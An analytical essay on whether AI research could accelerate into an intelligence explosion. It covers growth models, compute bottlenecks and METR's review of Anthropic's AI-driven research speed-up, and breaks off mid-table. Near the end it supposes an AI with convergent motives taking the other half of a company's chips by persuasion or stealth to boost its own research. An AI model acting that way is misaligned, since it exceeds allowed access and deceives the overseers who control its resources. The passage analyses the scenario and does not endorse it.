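Suppose each round of research takes three months and raises the level of software from A to A + A². Starting from 2, the level goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million at the end of the year. The level is still finite after every round, and only four rounds fit into a year. Under the continuous equation with the same rule, the level would reach infinity halfway through the first round, because every tiny improvement would immediately contribute to the next. With rounds of fixed length, no rule for the size of the improvements can produce singular growth.

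Singular growth is possible only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the rounds. Ord proves that the level of software reaches infinity by a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number.
- The level of software grows without bound as the rounds continue.

If the rounds last a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one year, and adding just 1 to the level each round produces singular growth. If they last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, and no improvement per round is large enough to produce singular growth. In Yudkowsky's 1996 example of ever-faster doublings, the rounds take a finite total time and the level rises without limit, so growth is singular. Ord traces the same idea to a 1985 paper by the computer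 scientist Ray Solomonoff.

The doubling time can fall even if the generation time doesn't. In the r = 1.2 example, doublings get steadily shorter, but this could be because each round brings a larger gain in the same amount of time. The doubling time halves with every six doublings, so if the first takes six months, it falls to three months once software is 64 times better. If a round can't take less than three months, the continuous equation stops being a good guide at about that point. If a round can take as little as one month, the equation might be usable until software is around 50,000 times better. Ord's result therefore counts strongly against infinite growth, but much less against a very large gain within a few years.

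Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and developing a better pretraining method takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

### What measurements could show

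Measuring growth rates over a limited period cannot prove or rule out an approaching singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Whether growth is singular depends on how the rate behaves at every later level. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. The standard model would treat this as a sign of singular growth, but if the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but never infinite. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

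Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is based on the logarithm of the odds of winning, so the odds themselves have grown roughly exponentially. The ECI raises the same problem for AI in general. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the exponential of the ECI score, and note that this choice doesn't affect their condition for accelerating software.

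A measure can also reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Ord says that METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack abilities that the test doesn't cover.

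Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress would begin as an exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI took over more of the work and the rounds of improvement got shorter. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it leveled off as software approached its limits. If rounds could get no shorter than a month and each made software 50% better, software would become about 130 times better each year in the third phase, without any further acceleration.

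## Whether computing power and experiments would hold progress back

Premise 5 is that no outside limit holds progress back before AI reaches transformative capability. In the last section's growth model, research effort rises in step with the number of AI researchers, but those researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a public product. If a company added AI researchers but no chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for results.

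### Thinking and experiments

Suppose each improvement takes one day of thinking and one experiment, and a company's chips can run ten experiments a day. Ten researchers would use all of that capacity, so a million would still produce only ten improvements a day. Economists call inputs like these complements. If researchers could instead work out an experiment's result by reasoning, thinking would substitute for compute, and more researchers would always help.

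Most work falls somewhere between these extremes. Economists measure where it falls using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute, a company will use about 20% more compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only about 5% more if σ is 0.5. When σ is below 1 and one input is fixed, output can't rise above a certain level, however much of the other input is added.

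That ceiling may be low or very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates it for several cases, giving thinking and compute equal weight.

| σ | Greatest possible speed-up with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives a similar ceiling for a job in which only some of the work gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

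speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If 80% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times faster. If that 80% becomes instantaneous, the job becomes only five times faster, because the other 20% still takes as long as before. These figures assume that the rest of the work doesn't change. If AI also chose experiments so well that it needed only half as many, the remaining 20% would shrink to 10% of the original time, and the job would be ten times faster.

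A ceiling on research speed would still allow fast progress at first. Suppose the next doubling of software efficiency would take eight months at today's level of effort, and AI raises effort to 30 times that level but no further. If r is 1.2 and λ is 1, the first five doublings take just under six months. The next five take more than eight years, because ideas keep getting harder to find while effort no longer grows. Whether progress would slow too early for premise 5 to hold depends on how many doublings transformative capability requires.

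### What the companies' choices show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, and for each they collected or estimated the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of chips and the amount of training compute. They then looked at how far companies moved towards compute as compute got cheaper relative to pay.

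In their baseline version, the two inputs to research are labour and compute, and the estimated σ is 2.58, which means they substitute easily for each other. Their other version replaces compute with near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the company's largest training runs, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

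The answers differ because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. As an invented example, suppose a company's pay and staff stay the same, compute falls to a quarter of its former price, and the company buys 16 times as much of it. A fourfold change in price has led to a sixteenfold change in compute per researcher, so σ is 2, since 4² is 16. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 16 times. A near-frontier experiment then costs four times as much as before, but the company can still run the same number per researcher, so σ is 0.

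The choice between the two versions depends on whether researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, which the data can't show. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments suggests a ratio closer to nine to one.

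The baseline result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, σ fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that in the intermediate case where σ is exactly 1, there would be no ceiling, but extra thinking would count for less without extra compute. They estimate that compute takes up about two thirds of research spending. Thinking contributes the other third, so r falls to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates of r below 1. The same reduction may not apply to Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes that figure as the return on cognitive input alone,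 so dividing it by three might count the bottleneck twice.

AI companies could find out much more by giving teams different amounts of compute at random and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether researchers could manage with less compute

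Forethought takes the bottleneck seriously but expects σ for AI research to be between about 0.83 and 1, higher than most estimates for other industries, such as one of 0.7 for American manufacturing. These estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Both differences are good reasons to give the manufacturing estimates little weight, but they are not evidence that σ is high for AI research.

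A company can reduce the compute it needs by running smaller experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. But better algorithms also make its largest training run more powerful, so it can run only as many experiments near that level as before. The company gains only if small experiments predict results at full size.

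Even then, the gain might come only once. Whitfill and Wu note that if researchers can always extrapolate from tests a thousandth of the size, they get a thousand times as many useful tests, but the conditions for an intelligence explosion don't change. The tests would have to keep getting smaller to keep up with a growing number of AI researchers.

There is also some evidence that small tests miss the most valuable ideas. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that improve capabilities most at large scale tend to take the most compute to find and validate. A researcher who tried one on a small model might see a gain of a few percent and drop it.

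Automated researchers could also choose better experiments and stop hopeless ones early. Forethought cites a survey in which eight human researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if all researchers were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, the manufacturing value of σ is probably too low for AI research, because it would cap the speedup at about six times even with an unlimited number of researchers far better than any human.

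The historical argument is stronger. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. Forethought argues that software progress would have slowed if it depended on those experiments. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero for near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed hardware, because the total supply of compute grew throughout that decade.

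Some improvements, such as better software tools around a finished model, need few large experiments. Forethought expects AI researchers to switch to whichever methods are least limited by compute. That would help for as long as those methods kept producing gains, and Ord doubts that software tools would do so for long.

The value of σ matters more as the amount of thinking grows. In the equal-weight model, a thousand times as much thinking makes research about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1. With 100,000 times as much thinking, the figures are about 20 and 316. Forethought therefore expects compute to matter mainly in the later stages. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

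### Many weak researchers and one excellent one

Even with plenty of compute for experiments, adding more AI researchers might not help much if they all lacked the same ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises the standard growth model for assuming that enough weak researchers are as good as one excellent one. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The model also implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a much better one.

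In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. AI progress feeds back into research by raising capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks.

If AI becomes more efficient but does not take on new tasks, the tasks that still need people limit how much research can speed up. For example, if AI can do 80% of the tasks and research needs every task in fixed proportions, even unlimited AI labour makes research only five times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), the limit is about 62 times.

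If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. A company with 100 researchers and enough compute to do the work of 1,000 more can never have the equivalent of more than 1,100 researchers, however many tasks its AI learns to do.

Each channel has its own r, and an explosion requires both values to be above 1. Tadepalli calculates r for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year, pooled from four estimates) by the growth rate of research labour (0.86), which gives 1.07.

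Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. He uses METR's time horizon and assumes that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the horizon growth that came from more compute, he gets a capability return of 3.45.

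These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of them from plausible ranges. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, which he says should not be read as the probability of an explosion. Most of the uncertainty came from the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion never happened in the 20% of draws where this progress was slowest, but one happened 85% of the time in the 20% where it was fastest.

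The 80% figure is more reliable than the 49% figure because both returns are divided by the same estimate of growth in research labour, so an error in that estimate can't change which return is lower. But the 80% figure depends on using a task's length to measure its difficulty. Judging which of ten ideas is worth testing might take an expert five minutes and still be beyond an AI that can write code for a week. If research contains many tasks like that, capability could be the tighter limit.

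The model also leaves out compute for experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges. It therefore addresses whether AI could supply enough research labour, but not whether there would be enough chips to test the resulting ideas.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad gives bottlenecks as one of several reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence because fast growth so often levels off, as population growth did after a famous 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

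One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, an inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad also cites Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace only by putting far more people and money into that research.

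The growth models already allow for ideas getting harder to find, and Moore's law can also support the case for fast gains. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and 43 years of Moore's law is about 21 doublings of transistor numbers, which gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Forethought reports about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of hardware research. Diminishing returns can therefore be severe and still leave r well above 1.

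Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If nine tenths of an algorithm's component processes can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. This is a serious objection to growth over many orders of magnitude. But he grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Premise 5 only requires progress to reach transformative capability, and nobody knows how far beyond human-level research that is.

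He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess, Go and weather prediction. For chess, this is partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Thorstad invited his opponents to name measures that have grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. On the figures Tadepalli uses, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. However, Tadepalli attributes only 46% of that growth to software, so the horizon would presumably have grown much more slowly with fixed hardware.

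Physical limits are a clearer problem for chips than for software. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. For software, Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that efficiency could improve about a trillionfold before reaching its limits. The estimate assumes that training the first AI as good as the best humans takes 10²⁹ operations, about 100,000 times as many as a person's learning takes. Human learning shows that closing this gap is physically possible, although it owes much of its efficiency to evolution. The remaining factor of ten million would come from learning more efficiently than the human brain does, which is much more speculative.

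### If software progress stalls

If a shortage of compute stopped the software loop from accelerating, AI could still help produce more compute. Forethought describes two further feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories, mines and power supply they require. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates, which leave aside regulation and conflict.

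| Loops in operation | Longest main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 10¹² |
| Software and chip technology | Putting new designs into production and making the chips (many months) | 75% | 10¹⁸ |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Building new factories (years) | 90% | 10²³ |

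Chip technology would probably be slower to automate than software. Much of the knowledge belongs to specialists who don't work at AI companies and pass it on from master to apprentice, so there is less data to train an AI on. Testing a new way of making chips also means working with physical materials. Chip production would be slower still to automate, because it requires advanced robots as well as construction and mining.

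The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because they have better returns. Hardware research has had high returns in the past, and if robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build. Growth would then continue, but the delays would set its pace, as they did in Chicago Pile-1.

Forethought argues that these delays would shrink, because AI would first speed up the steps with the shortest delays and could then use that progress to shorten the others. Thorstad accepts that mining, factory construction and energy supply could become faster, but finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and a single slow step might hold up the rest.

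In practice, the supply of hardware would keep growing even if AI contributed nothing to making it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or nearly 11-fold in two years. They add that more capable AI already brings companies more money to spend on chips. This would ease a hardware bottleneck over a few years, but not over a few months.

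Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip technology are not enough to accelerate progress, so it begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as chip production grows. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then slows until feedback loops in chips become the main driver of progress. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before software progress runs out. A short interval is likely in the rapid scenario and unlikely in the gradual one. In the bumpy scenario, it depends on whether a thousandfold software improvement is enough to reach transformative capability.

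## What has been measured inside AI companies

Premise 3 is that an AI can do AI research. The few companies that could show how much of this research AI already does, and how much faster it goes as a result, seldom publish the relevant records. In August 2026 Anthropic opened its records to the evaluation organisation METR. On 5 November METR published as much of what it had learned as Anthropic would allow.

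### METR's review of Anthropic

METR staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, they had test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, counts of lines of code, spending on AI agents, and past figures for algorithmic efficiency and training compute. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

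The main public measure of progress is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement is less precise and also draws on non-public evidence. METR thinks that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. METR's summary, available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, attributes the twofold estimate to most of the staff who worked on the project.

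According to the same summary, a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and relies on growing compute. To speed up, a company would probably need much more of some other input. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes the newer models. The increase therefore reflects more data,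 and we can't read it as a further acceleration between the two documents.

Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it. That argument is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included, but nobody outside the company can easily test those models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

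METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. With the old pace set at 1 and the present pace at 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. On these figures, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2).

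The effect on software alone could be larger. Anthropic's training compute presumably kept growing, even if no faster than before, and more compute raises scores. If half of the old progress came from compute and that half continues at its old pace, the other half has to go from 0.5 to 1.4 for the total to reach 1.9, which makes it 2.8 times as fast. But the growth in compute also limits what we can learn from the figures about a software intelligence explosion, because Anthropic did not make this progress with a fixed stock of chips.

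Some evidence suggests that the acceleration began without much help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, examines the jump in capability at Claude Mythos Preview and quotes Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the main advances, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. The article suggests more training compute as another likely cause. METR could judge that better because it had Anthropic's compute figures, but its finding covers the whole period, not this one model.

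On premise 3, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through work it does alone. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's view in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

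So in late 2026 premise 3 was true of a large part of the job at Anthropic but not all of it. The feedback loop can start before the premise is true of the rest. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

### The redactions and METR's other caveats

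METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on material readers couldn't see. The conclusions did depend on such material.

Anthropic removed material that included the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for premise 5. METR reports that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It says it isn't confident in this assessment because its understanding changed several times as more detailed information arrived. Readers can't check which bottlenecks METR considered or what changed its mind. The claim is also fairly modest, since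 a shortage of compute could slow progress considerably without preventing it.

Even the complete evidence would not have settled everything, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR worries about. That is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decides how much of it is necessary. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report.

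METR has some independence from the companies it assesses. It says on its research page that it accepts no payment for this work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models.

METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, because AI will take over more research tasks, and because the AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact. It may be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks whose answers are easy to check, or to reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low.

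A low starting point could inflate the result a lot, because the result is a comparison with those years. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter higher than it appeared then, the 1.9 falls to about 1.5.

The focus on checkable tasks matters more for premise 3. In an earlier METR note on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems graded by automated tests, people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed. Decisions about which experiments are worth running are harder to grade than code, and making them well may be a large part of what separates excellent researchers from average ones.

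### What the companies report about themselves

Before METR's review, Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged (added to the company's shared programs) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. By August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Thomas Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argued that the eightfold increase in code is informative about research output, even though it does not mean eight times as much research. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He noted that others at METR disagree.

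Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even free code could only double the output of each, by Amdahl's law. An eightfold rise in code output therefore means researchers have found some use for code beyond those proportions. In the intermediate case, where the elasticity of substitution σ is 1, research output would rise by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

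A reader of Kwa's post questioned whether the extra code is worth that much. When code becomes easy to produce, a team can try many more ideas in code while finding good ones only about as often as before. The amount of code then rises sharply, but the amount of useful research barely changes. Counting merged lines isn't enough to tell this case from a real doubling.

Anthropic itself was more cautious than Kwa. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled its pace. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", though with less conviction, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more.

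METR reviewed both the public August report and a private version. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The two organisations' estimates may be closer than this suggests. Anthropic compared its research with what it would achieve without AI, and METR's figures imply a factor of about 1.7 for that comparison, which is also less than two.

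Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but is giving her own view, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

In September Anthropic also published an R&D Automation Index, which tracks the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

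An extrapolation like that assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to hand over than the first, but people normally delegate the easiest tasks first. And if AI did 26% of the work instantly while the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The index is better evidence that AI's role is growing quickly than of how much AI speeds up research.

OpenAI makes a comparable claim. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. METR's November review covered only Anthropic, so there is no similar outside check on how much OpenAI's system speeds up its research.

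### Why self-reported speed-ups mislead

The largest estimates of productivity gains come from the researchers themselves. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them. METR's 2025 developer trial shows how wrong such impressions can be. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the programmers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent.

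Before starting, the programmers in METR's study expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's abstract, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces. Economics experts had predicted that AI would shorten the work by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

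This result is no longer evidence that AI slows programmers down, because the tools dated from early 2025 and the programmers knew their projects very well, having worked on them for an average of five years. It still shows that people who had just done the work could be wrong about whether AI had helped them at all.

METR later repeated the experiment and reported in a February update (METR 2026) that some developers and tasks had dropped out of the sample because developers had come to expect so much from AI. A programmer who expects AI to cut a task from a day to an hour has little reason to submit it to an experiment that may forbid AI. METR concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the true effect. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people choosier, but METR thought that rising expectations were the main cause.

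Surveys probably exaggerate how much AI helps, and experiments have begun to leave out the people it helps most. Anthropic's surveys had further problems. In its May review, METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising a staff survey.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares earlier estimates by Anthropic's researchers of how much AI raised their productivity. In February, the median researcher said Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos Preview, the geometric mean of the estimates was four times. Todd is sceptical that the gains were this large, citing METR's finding that programmers greatly overestimate them, and thinks AI probably had not helped enough to explain how capable Mythos was.

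Even if an answer of 12 is accurate, the company might be moving only twice as fast. That would happen if a little over half of the work became 12 times faster and the rest did not change. People also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who makes 12 charts in the time one used to take is 12 times as productive at making charts, but 11 of them may not have been worth making.

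### Acceleration from other causes

Researchers outside the companies can look for acceleration in public test results. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined four measures of capability. Epoch fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that climbs towards infinity at a definite date), and compared how well each predicted results that had not been used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures.

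Testing curves on unseen data is a good precaution, because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data. But Epoch found that the acceleration was driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can make the trend steeper even if AI played no part in inventing it. The trend might then continue at its new slope for years.

The same ambiguity affects METR's figure of 1.9, which compares average growth before and after October 2025. A single change to a higher, steady pace could produce that number, and so could a pace that has risen all year and is still rising. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased again recently, but the figures needed to distinguish the two cases aren't public.

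Another approach is to count discoveries. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had increased the rate. Companies cannot redact these records. But the records are a less direct guide to AI research, because an AI might find thousands of security flaws and still be of little use in designing a better training method. They also omit the algorithms that companies keep secret.

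### From a speed-up to criticality

If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the loop could still be either below or above the threshold in premise 4. A loop well below the threshold can produce a doubling, as in the earlier example of a company with a k of 0.5. A loop above the threshold would also pass through a twofold speed-up on its way to a larger one.

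To tell the two apart, we need to know how much the speed-up grows with each further gain in capability and how much harder the next gain becomes. Take two imaginary companies, both with a fixed number of staff and chips. At each of them the next step in capability would take people a year without AI, and AI currently doubles their speed, so the step takes six months. At both companies every step requires 1.2 times as much work as the one before. They differ in only one respect:

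- At company A, each step multiplies AI's speed-up by 1.5.
- At company B, each step multiplies it by 1.1.

The second step takes 6 × 1.2/1.5 = 4.8 months at company A and 6 × 1.2/1.1 ≈ 6.5 months at company B.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from AI today | 2 times | 2 times |
| First step | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second step | 4.8 months | 6.5 months |
| Fifth step | 2.5 months | 8.5 months |
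| Tenth step | 0.8 months | 13.1 months |
| All ten steps | 2.2 years | 7.6 years |
| Speed-up during the tenth step | 77 times | 4.7 times |

Company A accelerates because its speed-up grows faster than the difficulty of the work. Company B's AI also becomes more helpful with every step, but the company slows down because the difficulty grows faster than the speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues make the same comparison when they ask whether each extra point of capability adds at least 15% to research effort.

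An AI's present speed-up can also be misleading in the other direction. Company A would slow down too if each step were 1.6 times as hard as the one before, instead of 1.2 times, and company B would accelerate if each step were only 1.05 times as hard.

METR thinks that AI's contribution at Anthropic has increased over time, and the staff's own estimates of the speed-up doubled within a few months. If staff exaggerate by the same factor in every poll, the doubling is real, but they may exaggerate more when a new model impresses them. We would also have to know how much more capable the new model was, since a doubling implies a much stronger feedback loop if it followed a small gain in capability than if it followed a large one.

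On difficulty, METR reports no strong diminishing returns so far. It sees a significant risk of still faster progress, which is a weaker claim than that the loop will sustain an acceleration by itself. METR's evidence comes from a period when compute was growing, whereas the two imaginary companies had no growth in compute.

Repeating the review would help tell company A from company B, but the difference would be hard to see in practice. After two steps, roughly a year from the start, company A would be moving at about 3.1 times the pace of people without AI, and company B at about 1.7 times. METR's present range, from 1.3 to 3, is wider than that gap, and METR would first have to subtract whatever Anthropic had gained from new chips and new employees.

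## What the two ideas imply together about speed and suddenness

The comparison of companies A and B does not depend on their AI's goals. Instrumental convergence would give the AI its own reasons to improve itself, which would add another source of research effort but would not make the next discovery easier to find.

### Four combinations

An AI may or may not have convergent motives, and the feedback loop may be above or below the threshold, which gives four cases. To compare them, suppose a company has automated all its research. It runs its AI researchers on half its chips and uses the rest to serve customers, and with that much research effort the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. An AI without convergent motives uses only the chips it is given, while one with them also gets the other half, by persuasion or stealth, and so doubles the research effort. The table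 uses the standard growth model, with λ equal to 1.

| | Below the threshold (r = 0.7) | Above the threshold (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
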